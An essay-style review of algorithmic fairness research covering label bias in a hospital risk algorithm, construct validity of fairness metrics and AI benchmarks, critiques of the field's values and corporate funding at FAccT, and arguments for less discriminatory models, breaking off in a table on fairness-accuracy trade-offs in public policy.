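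Equal error rates would have been no more informative if the auditor had counted errors against cost rather than illness. Suppose two groups have 100 patients each. In group A, 20 people are seriously ill and all 20 have high costs. In group B, 40 people are seriously ill, but only 20 of them get enough treatment to have high costs. A perfect predictor of high costs selects 20 people from each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. Judged against cost, it has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups, so it also satisfies equalised odds. Yet it finds everyone who is seriously ill in group A and only half of those in group B. A bias mitigation method would not change this predictor because it already satisfies both measures.

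Any flaw in the target also affects a fairness metric based on it. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) makes the same point more generally and offers a statistical test for algorithms that predict the wrong quantity. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with separate evidence of health, including diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings.

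### What a different target would have changed

The study's most quoted figure, that the share of Black patients among those selected automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues swapped white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This requires knowing how ill each patient turned out to be, which a working algorithm has to predict. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, wrongly attribute the rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

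To test the effect of a different target, they trained three new models in the same way and compared the patients with the highest 3% of scores.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
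| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, a smaller effect than in the simulation but still a large one. The selected group then accounted for less of the total spending. This matters to a health system because the programme was partly meant to reduce costs, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was a reasonable choice. Whether cost was the wrong target depends on the programme's purpose. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue on these grounds that an audit should examine who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered.

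The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect target too. A patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so the count may understate illness among people with poor access to care. If it does, the true disparity was larger. Being ill also does not guarantee that a patient will benefit from the programme.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for almost 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%. Doctors had corrected much less of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

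When a model is trained to predict a flawed stand-in for the true outcome, such as arrests instead of crimes, predicting the stand-in more accurately can mean predicting the true outcome less accurately. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences to get the same record, and so is less likely to offend again, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to a model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, leaving out an input improves predictions of the true outcome if, with the other inputs held fixed, that input is related to the recorded and true outcomes in opposite directions.

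They also tried this on a synthetic version of the hospital data, using two models that predicted costs. One used only current health, and the other also used past costs and demographic details. The first model found more patients with high needs and enrolled more Black patients at every programme size they tested. The synthetic records only approximate the real ones, so the size of this advantage at an actual hospital is uncertain.

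### The assumption that the system works

The health-care algorithm did at least predict costs well. Raji and colleagues argue that many systems do nothing useful and that people who debate the ethics of AI tend to overlook this. They borrow the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats the exaggerated claims of a technology's sellers. Fairness researchers often look for the best balance between accuracy and fairness. This treats the model without a fairness constraint as the ideal predictor, which it is only if the data and labels are valid. One early mitigation method removed disparities while preserving the model's ranking of people, which makes sense only if the ranking was right.

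They reviewed 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in a database of AI incidents and controversies that journalists contribute to, and sorted the failures into four groups.

Some systems attempt impossible tasks. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Even without racial bias, software cannot infer criminality from a face. Raji and colleagues also put many predictive policing tools in this group, because accurate records of when and where crimes happen do not exist.

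Other failures come from engineering, including poor design, careless implementation and missing safety features. When the UK government investigated cheating in English tests that foreign students took for their visas, the testing company used voice recognition to look for impostors. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, and officials began cancelling visas. Idaho discarded two thirds of its historical records because of errors, then used the rest to build a formula for setting disability assistance.

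A third group of systems fails after deployment, when conditions change, someone attacks the systems, or people use them in unexpected ways. For example, Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year.

The remaining failures are failures in communication. For example, the accounting start-up ScaleFactor advertised AI, while former employees said dozens of human accountants did most of the work.

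A collection of known failures can't show how often AI systems fail, because it rarely includes systems that work. The cases also predate today's far more capable models, which should avoid some engineering failures but cannot supply the missing crime records.

Raji and colleagues think that whether a system works comes before most other ethical questions. But evaluators cannot always settle that before they turn to fairness. Raji and colleagues mention facial recognition tools that fail on women with darker skin. Such a tool may work well on average, and people would discover this failure only by comparing groups, which is what fairness metrics are for.

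### Whether to use a predictive tool at all

Coston and colleagues use validity to decide whether an institution should adopt a predictive tool at all. They worry that the usual ethics checklists are written as if the tool will go ahead, and only cover whether its developers have completed every step. They instead propose a set of questions for the people who would build, buy, use or be affected by the tool. These people first describe the decision and what it should achieve. To examine construct validity, they then say what they would ask an oracle that knew the future.

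Call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. They need to know whether a child will suffer harm or neglect, but the available records show something else, such as whether anyone reported the family again. People can report a family when nothing is wrong, or fail to report one when a child is suffering, and they are more likely to report poor families and families of colour regardless of the real risk. Coston and colleagues call this difference between the intended and recorded outcomes "target misalignment".

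Past decisions also affect the outcomes on record. If an investigation led to help for a family, the record may show that the child was safe. A model trained on this record may then rate similar families as low risk. If they are not investigated as a result, they would miss the kind of help that kept the first child safe.

The inputs may also be unsuitable, as when someone tries to predict crime from faces. The population in the data may be unsuitable too. Lenders see repayment only for applicants whose loans they approved, and Coston and colleagues found in earlier work that disparities among approved applicants considerably understated those among all applicants. They also cite a study of New York's stop-and-frisk policing in which a model could have equal error rates for the people police had stopped but significantly unequal ones for the city's residents as a whole. In both cases, a researcher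 could calculate the fairness metric correctly and still get the wrong answer for the people the tool will affect.

The proposal has limits, most of which Coston and colleagues acknowledge. It is an outline they had not yet tried with practitioners. Some misalignment is unavoidable, if only because the data come from the past, and the questions do not specify how much is acceptable. A county that rejects the tool must still decide how to respond to hotline calls, and its call workers' own judgements may be no more valid than the tool's predictions. The questions would be more useful if agencies also applied them to whatever the tool would replace.

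### The same weakness in other benchmarks

Weak validity is common well beyond fairness research. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, drawn from 46,114 papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The benchmarks covered reasoning, programming, alignment and many other subjects. Nearly all had a weakness in how their creators defined what they were measuring, chose tasks, scored answers or interpreted results.

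About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity.

These percentages describe what researchers reported, so a benchmark without such evidence may still be valid. The reviewers' judgements were also somewhat subjective. When two of them assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement score was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review did not compare fairness benchmarks with the rest, so it can't show whether they are better or worse than average. But its findings make it hard to criticise fairness researchers in particular for a failing that most of their colleagues share.

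### What a failure of validity discredits

Critics differ on how much to conclude from this. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that the systematic lack of construct validity, or of evidence for it, makes many AI benchmarks largely useless and misleading. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* argues that nobody should use an invalid measurement, however reliable or convenient. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) holds that validity depends on the conclusion drawn from a score, so a benchmark can support one conclusion but not another. It recommends that researchers state and check the conditions each conclusion requires.

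The hospital case supports this last view. The algorithm's scores were sound for forecasting costs but not for deciding who was sickest, so calling them simply valid or invalid would miss what went wrong. *Measuring what Matters* similarly considers GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics but less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning. A fairness metric may likewise measure unequal false alarms well but injustice badly.

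Some measures should be abandoned because they do not justify any conclusion. Examples include a criminality score based on a photograph and a teacher's rating that jumps from 6 to 96 in a year.

It is much harder to conclude that people should stop measuring unfairness. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed a biased measure by using better ones, and without numbers they could hardly have shown that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses optimism that the formal methods of psychology can repair AI evaluation more widely. But the hospital's scores could be checked against blood tests and diagnoses, and courts have no comparable record of who commits crimes. Until courts have such a record, the makers of a tool like COMPAS can defend it only as a predictor of arrests, and would have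 to explain why a judge should use predictions of arrests.

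## The case that the field's research values need examination

Most fairness papers test a model on a dataset and leave others to study how people use its output, such as what a judge does with a risk score. Critics trace this habit to computer scientists learning to admire work that is general, precise and reusable. They object to researchers treating these qualities as neutral standards of good work, rather than to the qualities themselves. They say researchers rarely ask which kinds of unfairness these standards lead the field to overlook.

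### Five abstraction traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues make an influential version of the argument in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Computer science students learn early to abstract, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Selbst and colleagues argue that abstraction fails for fairness because fairness is a property of an institution, such as a court, and not of a tool the court uses. They describe five "traps" that researchers can fall into when they abstract away the institution.

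Researchers fall into the framing trap when they leave out part of the system that is supposed to be fair. US judges use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial, but they may depart from the recommendation. Suppose a tool recommends release for 70 of 100 Black defendants and 70 of 100 white defendants. The judge detains the other 30 in each group, and also rejects 10% of the recommendations to release white defendants and 30% of those to release Black defendants. The court then releases 63 white defendants and 49 Black defendants, a gap of 14 percentage points that researchers would miss if they examined only the tool's recommendations.

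The portability trap comes from the wish to build something once and use it everywhere. Predicting reoffending, loan default and poor performance at work can all look like the same classification problem to a programmer. Selbst and colleagues mention a well-regarded paper that offers a "fair wrapper" for any classifier. They compare such tools to French generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa, where the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity. Even two courts in the same country may have different concerns about fairness.

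Formulas also leave out parts of what people mean by fairness, a problem called the formalism trap. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks US law, but may be free to fire the same person for another reason, even though the outcome is the same. The four-fifths rule is only the first step in a legal argument. An employer whose hiring test fails the rule can reply that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. The person suing can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less. Software that checks only the ratio leaves out these later steps.

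A new tool can also change how the people around it behave, and researchers who ignore this fall into the ripple effect trap. A judge might defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as interference by a private company. Either tendency could grow as the scores become familiar. Selbst and colleagues cite a study of two otherwise identical hospitals where the introduction of CT scanners gave radiologists and technicians a new source of conflict.

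Finally, a researcher who starts with a technology may never consider doing without it, which is known as the solutionism trap. For example, courts often want to predict which defendants will miss a hearing. Some may miss it because they are poor and cannot afford the journey or the time off work, in which case practical help might achieve more than a better prediction.

A tool that avoids the traps by taking proper account of one court will not be portable to another, and a model that included everyone who affects a decision would be impossible to build. As a compromise, Selbst and colleagues propose including at least one social element, such as judges' responses to the scores, alongside the technical one. Narrow tests are also useful. In the bail example, an investigator who knows that the tool has no gap can conclude that the 14 points come from the judge, but the tool's passing does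 not show that the court is fair.

### Technical fairness and social fairness

In *The Myth in the Methodology*, Green and Hu (2018) object to treating a technical criterion of fairness as if it were the social ideal. They say the field assumes that a single general rule or statistic can define fairness, and that any system that satisfies the definition is fair.

Individual fairness requires a formula for similarity, and researchers who choose one settle the disputed question of which people are alike without any argument about it. Group metrics have a different weakness, because they compare people with one another and leave out what each person is owed regardless of how others fare. If a tool wrongly flags 40% of the people who would not reoffend in each of two groups, the gap in false positive rates is zero, but the people wrongly flagged still have good reason to complain. Green and Hu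 point out that the dispute over COMPAS drew attention to the difference between Black and white defendants and away from the tool's high error rates for both.

Green and Hu also dislike the phrase "impossibility of fairness", which researchers use for the proof that three particular statistics cannot all balance. They worry that researchers will treat the proof as a reason to stop arguing about which choice among the statistics is right, even though it does not show that every choice is equally good.

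In their sentencing example, judges try to deter crime, rehabilitate offenders, deliver just punishment and prevent further offences by keeping people locked up. Only the last of these aims has a measure that suits machine learning, namely reoffending. A risk score may therefore lead judges to put more weight on that aim, which would change sentencing policy without a public decision. Selbst and colleagues raise the same possibility, but neither paper measures whether judges' priorities have changed.

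Green and Hu are less convincing about what fairness researchers believe. Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that many of these researchers know their formulas leave out important parts of fairness.

Green and Hu want democratic deliberation to play as large a part as technical analysis, but deliberation has problems too. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, criticises a study that proposed choosing fairness metrics by asking people which came closest to their own idea of fairness. The proposal depends on people being good judges of fairness and broadly agreeing about it. But Americans have argued for decades over affirmative action, the policy of increasing the representation of historically marginalised groups in universities and workplaces. A public meeting about a risk score would face similar disagreements, although its participants, unlike survey respondents, could answer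 each other.

### Accuracy is a value too

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, compare the usual search for a balance between fairness and accuracy to a company's choice of how many cars and planes to build from a fixed supply of steel. Building more cars means building fewer planes, but whether more fairness means less accuracy depends on what counts as a correct decision. Researchers usually count a decision as correct if it matches the label in the dataset.

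Those labels may record past discrimination. Cooper and Abrams cite US lenders who denied loans to qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely to default. Suppose 60 of 100 Black applicants would repay a loan, but the records wrongly class 20 of the 60 as defaulters. One model copies the records and approves 40 people, while another approves all 60 who would repay.

| | Agreement with the records | Agreement with what applicants would do |
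|---|---|---|
| Model that approves 40 | 100% | 80% |
| Model that approves 60 | 80% | 100% |

The second model is 20 percentage points more accurate, but a researcher who has only the records would report that it sacrifices 20 points of accuracy for fairness. Cooper and Abrams add that researchers often write about the "cost of fairness" and rarely about the "cost of accuracy". This puts the burden of justification on fairness alone.

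The argument does not remove the trade-off. In the earlier hiring example, the records of who was qualified were correct, so the accuracy lost to equalised odds was a real loss. Some computer scientists also argue that accuracy should take priority in medicine, because a fairness constraint could lead doctors to miss more cancers. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about which harms matter most, so it supports Cooper and Abrams's claim that accuracy involves values.

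Cooper describes a less obvious value judgement in work by Dutta and colleagues, who showed mathematically that, under ideal conditions, a classifier can be optimal for both accuracy and equal opportunity. They argued that the trade-off appears in practice because the available data describe disadvantaged groups less reliably. Their remedy is to collect more facts about the disadvantaged group, which improves its results and leaves the other group's unchanged. Cooper objects that people who already face more surveillance would have to accept still more, while privileged people would give up nothing.

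More data can also help the people it describes. Researchers found the bias in the hospital algorithm because they had diagnoses and blood tests as well as costs. Cooper accepts that extra data collection may be more acceptable in health care than in mortgage lending. Cooper suggests that researchers state how much surveillance they would tolerate, then vary that limit to see whether their conclusions change, as they already do with their mathematical assumptions.

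### Nine themes of criticism

These arguments belong to a much larger literature. Weinberg's survey covers 58 works published between 2015 and 2021 and finds nine themes. Five concern how researchers set up a problem: how they define fairness, formulate tasks, use abstraction, classify people by race and deal with long-term effects. The other four concern power and consent. Critics say companies use fairness measures to avoid regulation, affected people have no say in design, and researchers collect data without permission. They also object to "predatory inclusion", in which marginalised groups become part of AI systems on terms that harm them.

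Green and Hu's complaint is mostly about definition, Selbst and colleagues' is about abstraction, and Cooper's objection to extra surveillance is about data collection. Cooper and Abrams examine the accuracy side of the comparison between fairness and accuracy, which work on fairness metrics tends to miss.

Weinberg also describes an older dispute in which a technical definition changed a political argument. When US civil rights and feminist activists challenged insurers for setting prices by risk class, the industry promoted "actuarial fairness" as a complex and apolitical matter. People then argued more about whether the predictions were accurate and less about whether insurers should sort customers this way at all.

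Weinberg's survey describes what critics say but cannot show how often they are right. It includes only works presented as critiques of computational fairness methods, so it would miss an ordinary technical paper in which a fairness researcher had already dealt with these problems.

### What machine-learning papers value

The best count of research values is in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues. They studied the 100 most cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. Six researchers shared the reading of each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences, recording every quality that a sentence presented as desirable in research.

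| Value | Papers that uphold it |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight percent mentioned no social need, and only 15% gave any explanation of how the research would meet one. Only two mentioned possible harm, one of them in passing, although the sample included work on identifying people in images and swapping faces in video. Efficiency rarely meant saving resources. Only 15% of the papers that promoted it emphasized needing few resources, and none presented evidence that it could reduce carbon emissions or hardware use.

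Deciding which values a paper upholds takes judgement. Two people annotated 40% of the papers, and their agreement on these values was moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed more about social need (0.60) and possible harm (0.79). Other readers might get somewhat different percentages, but would be unlikely to find many discussions of harm that all six researchers had missed.

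Among the highly cited papers in the sample, the share with a corporate author or corporate funding rose from 45% in 2008 and 2009 to 79% in 2018 and 2019. The share with authors from the largest technology firms rose from 13% to 47%. Corporate authorship is less common among ordinary papers. In the later period, 55% of the sample had a corporate author, while a separate automated count of papers from 2019 found 30% at ICML and 35% at NeurIPS. Birhane and colleagues think the leading values suit large companies, which have the most data and computing power. The counts are consistent with this view, but they do not show that company money changed what researchers valued.

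These findings are about machine learning in general, so applying them to fairness research is an inference, and part of it almost certainly fails. A paper about biased loan decisions names a social need by stating its subject, and fairness researchers are very unlikely to ignore harm in 98% of their papers. A preference for performance, generality and novelty could more plausibly apply, because fairness researchers submit work to the same conferences. For example, the paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro that introduced equalised odds appeared at NeurIPS.

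### What the fairness conference publishes

Direct evidence about the field comes from its main conference, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which began in 2018. For *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues read and classified 224 papers and abstracts from the conference's first four years. A paper could fall into several categories.

Fairness was a topic in 69% of the papers, transparency and accountability in 26% each, and long-term impact in 17%. As the critics would expect, most fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes between groups, and few dealt with fair procedures. Work on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards and included little about regulation or how to enforce it.

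The conference also published non-technical work. Laufer and colleagues classed 61.3% of the papers as science and engineering and 29.7% as humanities, social sciences and arts. Almost a third used qualitative methods such as interviews. Work on law, social science and ethics became more common over the four years, so a description based on the early papers would soon have been outdated.

Laufer and colleagues also emailed a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers and received 60 replies (6.5%). On average, respondents rated work on algorithms fairly high for intellectual merit but below three other topics for its effect on society and its priority for the future. Some complained that researchers make small improvements to technologies without asking whether anyone should use them. Others thought there was already too much criticism, and one feared that FAccT was turning into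 "a community of people that complains about stuff". There were too few replies to tell how common these views are.

Of the 54 respondents who described their politics, 67% chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". Laufer and colleagues disclose that all five of them are also on the liberal or progressive side. Cooper is one of the five, so this study is not fully independent of the argument about accuracy. If unexamined values can distort technical research, they can also distort criticism of it, so the critics' values need examining as well as the engineers'.

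The people whom FAccT papers study are mostly Western. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) examined 416 papers from 2018 to 2022. Of the 128 that used data about people and made clear which country they came from, 84% relied entirely on Western participants and 63% entirely on Americans. For comparison, an earlier analysis of CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, found that 73% of papers relied on Western samples.

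Much of this comes from researchers reusing a few convenient datasets. Septiandri and colleagues counted a dataset's participants once for every paper that used it, so the 1,000 customers in German Credit, which 13 papers used, became 13,000 participants. By this count, 93.6% of all participants were American. The figure is a reasonable measure of what the conference relies on, but it greatly exaggerates how many different Americans researchers studied. Only researchers who interviewed or surveyed local people themselves made the samples more diverse. Collecting data this way takes far more time than downloading a dataset, and researchers have little reason to do it in a field that rewards new algorithms.

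### Corporate money at FAccT

Some of the companies whose systems FAccT researchers criticise also help to fund the conference. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) lists Google DeepMind, Facebook AI, Microsoft, IBM, Twitter and OpenAI among its 2021 sponsors, along with several charitable foundations. At least nine members of the steering committee worked for technology firms. Young and colleagues argue that these ties help companies to appear ethical and make it harder for people harmed by their products to be heard.

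Their main example is an audit that FAccT published in 2021. Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants, set the limits of the study and paid researchers at Northeastern University to examine its product. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. The lead researcher sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. The audit found that the software met the four-fifths rule, and the company later advertised it as "independently audited".

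Young and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers disclosed the funding and the limits. The paper also states that Pymetrics did not alter the audit's methods or results. The researchers gave up some independence and in return could examine source code that companies usually keep secret. The more serious problem is the choice of question, because the audit did not challenge the company's definition of fairness.

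Company funding could bias fairness research, as evidence from medicine suggests. Reviews of clinical trials have repeatedly found that company-funded studies tend to favour the company's product, even when their methods are rigorous, because researchers can choose which results to publish and how to interpret them. Young and colleagues present no such comparison for fairness research, so the size of any bias there is unknown. Research with company support can also include criticism of companies. Weinberg's survey of critiques, which received funding from a US government programme run in collaboration with Amazon, includes the charge that companies use fairness to avoid regulation.

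Young and colleagues want a public register of research funding across computing and a much larger role for activists and advocates at FAccT. In 2022 the conference began publishing more detailed funding disclosures. These disclosures help readers judge a study but do not change who decides what it examines.

### Values without a setting

In *CounterFAccTual*, Gansky and McDonald argue that FAccT researchers are wrong to try to secure fairness while designing a system, because the outcome depends mostly on what happens once people use it. They compare a hospital administrator buying protective masks in 2022 with a hobby carpenter buying one in 2019. The manufacturer can test how well a mask works, but it cannot decide how carefully each buyer should check the supply, because that depends on what could go wrong for that buyer.

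Gansky and McDonald apply this criticism to proposals for attaching detailed documentation to datasets and models, sometimes in the style of a nutrition label. Supporters expect such documents to make developers more thoughtful, help buyers choose better products and give injured people evidence for a complaint. Gansky and McDonald reply that these benefits depend on buyers checking the documents, injured people knowing which system harmed them, and courts being able to provide a remedy.

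This is a good reason not to rely on documentation alone, but a weaker reason to do less of it. Gansky and McDonald themselves say that effective oversight requires information about where data and models came from. A well-functioning court would need such records, and companies could not easily create them years later. Their essay discusses selected proposals but does not test whether documentation has helped anyone.

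One defence of FAccT is that it published all these criticisms itself, in papers by Selbst, Birhane, Laufer, Young, Gansky, Septiandri and their colleagues. Its call for papers also covers material and environmental effects, so its organisers do not define the subject as narrowly as some critics suggest. However, the call does not show how much of this work the conference accepts.

Young and colleagues answer that publishing critical papers beside company-funded ones creates an appearance of consensus and lends the companies respectability. This may be partly true, but it makes the accusation very hard to disprove. If the conference is accused of silencing critics when it rejects their papers and of exploiting them when it accepts them, nothing it publishes could count in its favour. Its decisions about funding, committee seats and conflicts of interest are better evidence, because critics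 can say in advance what would count as an improvement.

### Whether research priorities reach practice

Researchers' values matter more when other people use their work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who develop AI in companies. In the early studies, many participants had never tested a system for fairness, and those who had often did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. Studies since 2023 more often describe established procedures, specialist staff and regular use of fairness toolkits. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they reported that AI ethics had become more important.

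Research may have contributed to these changes, since toolkits put its metrics into software that companies can use. But participants in the US and Britain often said that company policies and public debate had made them aware of the subject, while those in the European Union often mentioned regulation. Fairness research may also have influenced those policies and laws, but the review does not trace that influence. Most of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the evidence is mostly about what practitioners say they do and does not show that their systems became fairer.

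The remaining difficulties support some of the critics' predictions. Practitioners still have trouble fitting general tools to particular products and industries, as Selbst and colleagues would expect in a field that prizes portability. Documentation has become more routine and now counts towards some staff's performance targets, but some practitioners worry that it will turn into a compliance exercise, much as Gansky and McDonald feared.

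In one survey in the review, Jakesch and colleagues found that AI practitioners were more likely than the general public to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public was more inclined to put safety and privacy first. Practitioners' answers may differ from what they do under a deadline, but the survey suggests that they don't care only about performance. It also suggests that researchers could take fairness very seriously and still neglect what the public cares about most.

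Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, and Selbst is another of the nine. All of them had published studies that qualified for inclusion. They know the subject well, but they are partly assessing their own work, so a review by outsiders would be a useful check on their account of progress.

### What would show that values matter

A value judgement can change a result, as when choosing a different target for the hospital algorithm nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group with the highest scores. It is harder to know whether researchers who start from different values would make such choices more often, and whether people would be better off if they did.

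Part of this is fairly easy to investigate. Birhane and colleagues have published their annotation scheme, and others could use it to compare fairness papers with machine-learning papers from the same years and conferences. This would give a direct count of the values expressed in fairness papers, instead of an inference from machine learning in general. The count would only measure what authors write, and they can add a paragraph about justice without changing their research.

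Researchers could measure the effect of company funding by having two teams audit each of a range of products, one with company funding and one without. Both teams would need the same access to the product and would have to publish whatever they found. If the company-funded teams reported fewer problems or chose easier questions, the worry about sponsorship would rest on evidence from fairness research itself rather than on a comparison with medicine.

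The most informative test would compare two ways of working. Several courts could ask research teams to help reduce unfairness in decisions about release before trial. Half the teams, chosen at random, would try to improve a fairness metric with as little loss of accuracy as possible. The other half would first work out the aim with defendants, judges and court staff, and would be free to recommend something other than a model. All teams would have the same budget. Before the teams started, critics and defenders of technical work would agree on what to measure, such as missed hearings, days in jail and differences between groups.

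If the two approaches led to different proposals but similar results, the critics would have shown that values affect research, but not that their own values improve it. They could still argue that defendants have a right to help shape the systems used to judge them, whatever the results. No experiment could settle that claim, but the critics could no longer support it by promising better results.

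## The case for continuing and repairing technical fairness work

Defenders of fairness research argue that computation can do certain jobs within a wider effort against injustice, and that researchers can repair many of the faults critics have found. Few claim that a better algorithm can make an institution fair. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes four such jobs, partly to address critics who want fundamental social change and doubt that computing has anything to contribute.

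### Four jobs for computing

One use of technical fairness work is to find bias in existing systems. Latanya Sweeney found that searches for first names common among African Americans were more likely to bring up adverts about arrests. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that several commercial face-analysis systems performed significantly worse on women and on people with darker skin. Neither study proposed a fix, but Microsoft and IBM reported improving their systems in response to the second. After further research and campaigning, several US cities banned police use of facial recognition.

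Computation also requires people to state their goals exactly. A council might promise to use its housing fund to protect families from eviction without deciding what that means. Suppose it can help only one of two families. Help would cut family A's risk of eviction from 40% to 10%, and family B's from 90% to 80%. If the council wants as few evictions as possible, it should help A, but if it wants to protect whoever is in most danger, it should help B. Abebe and colleagues cite research on subsidies in which two reasonable goals of this kind could lead to completely opposite orders of priority. A programmer has to choose one goal, and residents can challenge the choice if the council makes it public.

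Technical experts are also well placed to explain what technology cannot do. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement planned to use an algorithm to judge whether visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society. A group of computing researchers told the agency that no computational method could assess this reliably, and it later dropped the plan. The proof that risk scores cannot meet several fairness criteria at once is similarly useful because it applies to any method of assigning risk, including human judgement.

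The last job is to draw attention to old problems. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is mainly about poverty, but it probably reached more readers as a book about algorithms than it would have as a book about welfare policy.

Technical fairness work can go wrong. US regulators introduced the four-fifths rule to help people spot possible discrimination, but some practitioners now treat it as a target and overlook other kinds of bias. Even a precise diagnosis may not lead to change. Americans have long known the extent of homelessness but have not agreed to do enough about it.

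### Less discriminatory models

A gap in selection rates can help someone win a court case even if it captures only part of what people mean by fairness. US law prohibits some practices that have a "disparate impact", meaning they disadvantage a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. An employer can prove a business need for a hiring test and still lose if an alternative would have met that need with less impact on the group, and the same is true of lenders and landlords defending their practices.

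Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a predictive model almost always has a less discriminatory alternative, because many models for the same task are equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. The table adds a second, invented model to the earlier example of an employer who screens 100 applicants from each of two groups.

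| | Original model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 50 (45 qualified) | 44 (42 qualified) |
| Selected from group B | 30 (30 qualified) | 36 (33 qualified) |
| Qualified people among the 80 selected | 75 | 75 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.60 | 0.82 |

With either model, 75 of the 80 people the employer selects are qualified, so it would struggle to argue that it needed the original. The original model gave qualified people in both groups a 75% chance of selection, while the alternative gives them 70% in group A and 82.5% in group B. The alternative is less discriminatory in the legal sense, which concerns overall selection rates, but it fails equal opportunity.

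Outsiders rarely have the data to find an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups. Black and colleagues therefore want the law to require companies to make a reasonable search for one before they use a model in employment, housing or credit. Developers already train many versions of a model to find the most accurate, so they could record the gap for each version and choose the one with the smallest gap from among the most accurate.

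The best real-world test of this idea had a mixed result. Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, agreed in 2020 to let a civil rights law firm examine its model. The firm found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. It then tried every subset of the model's inputs, adjusted the training settings, and found several models with smaller gaps. According to Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, the alternative was somewhat less accurate, but the firm considered its performance equivalent. Upstart disagreed and declined to adopt the firm's approach. The work took almost two years, and by then Upstart had changed its model.

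The case shows that a search can find models with smaller gaps, but it doesn't show that these models involve no trade-offs or that a company will use them. The legal pressure to search has also weakened. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) reports that several federal and state regulators had told firms to look for alternatives, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order left the civil rights statutes in place, so people can still bring their own cases.

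### How much accuracy fairness costs

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) measured how much improving fairness reduced accuracy in four settings where a programme could help only a limited number of people or places.

| Setting | What the model had to find | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people with mental health needs at risk of going back to jail | White and non-white people |
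| San Jose, California | Apartment buildings and similar properties with serious safety violations | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |
| San Salvador, El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | Students much older than their classmates, and other students |
| DonorsChoose, a US crowdfunding site | 1,000 classroom projects at risk of going unfunded | Schools with more and less poverty |

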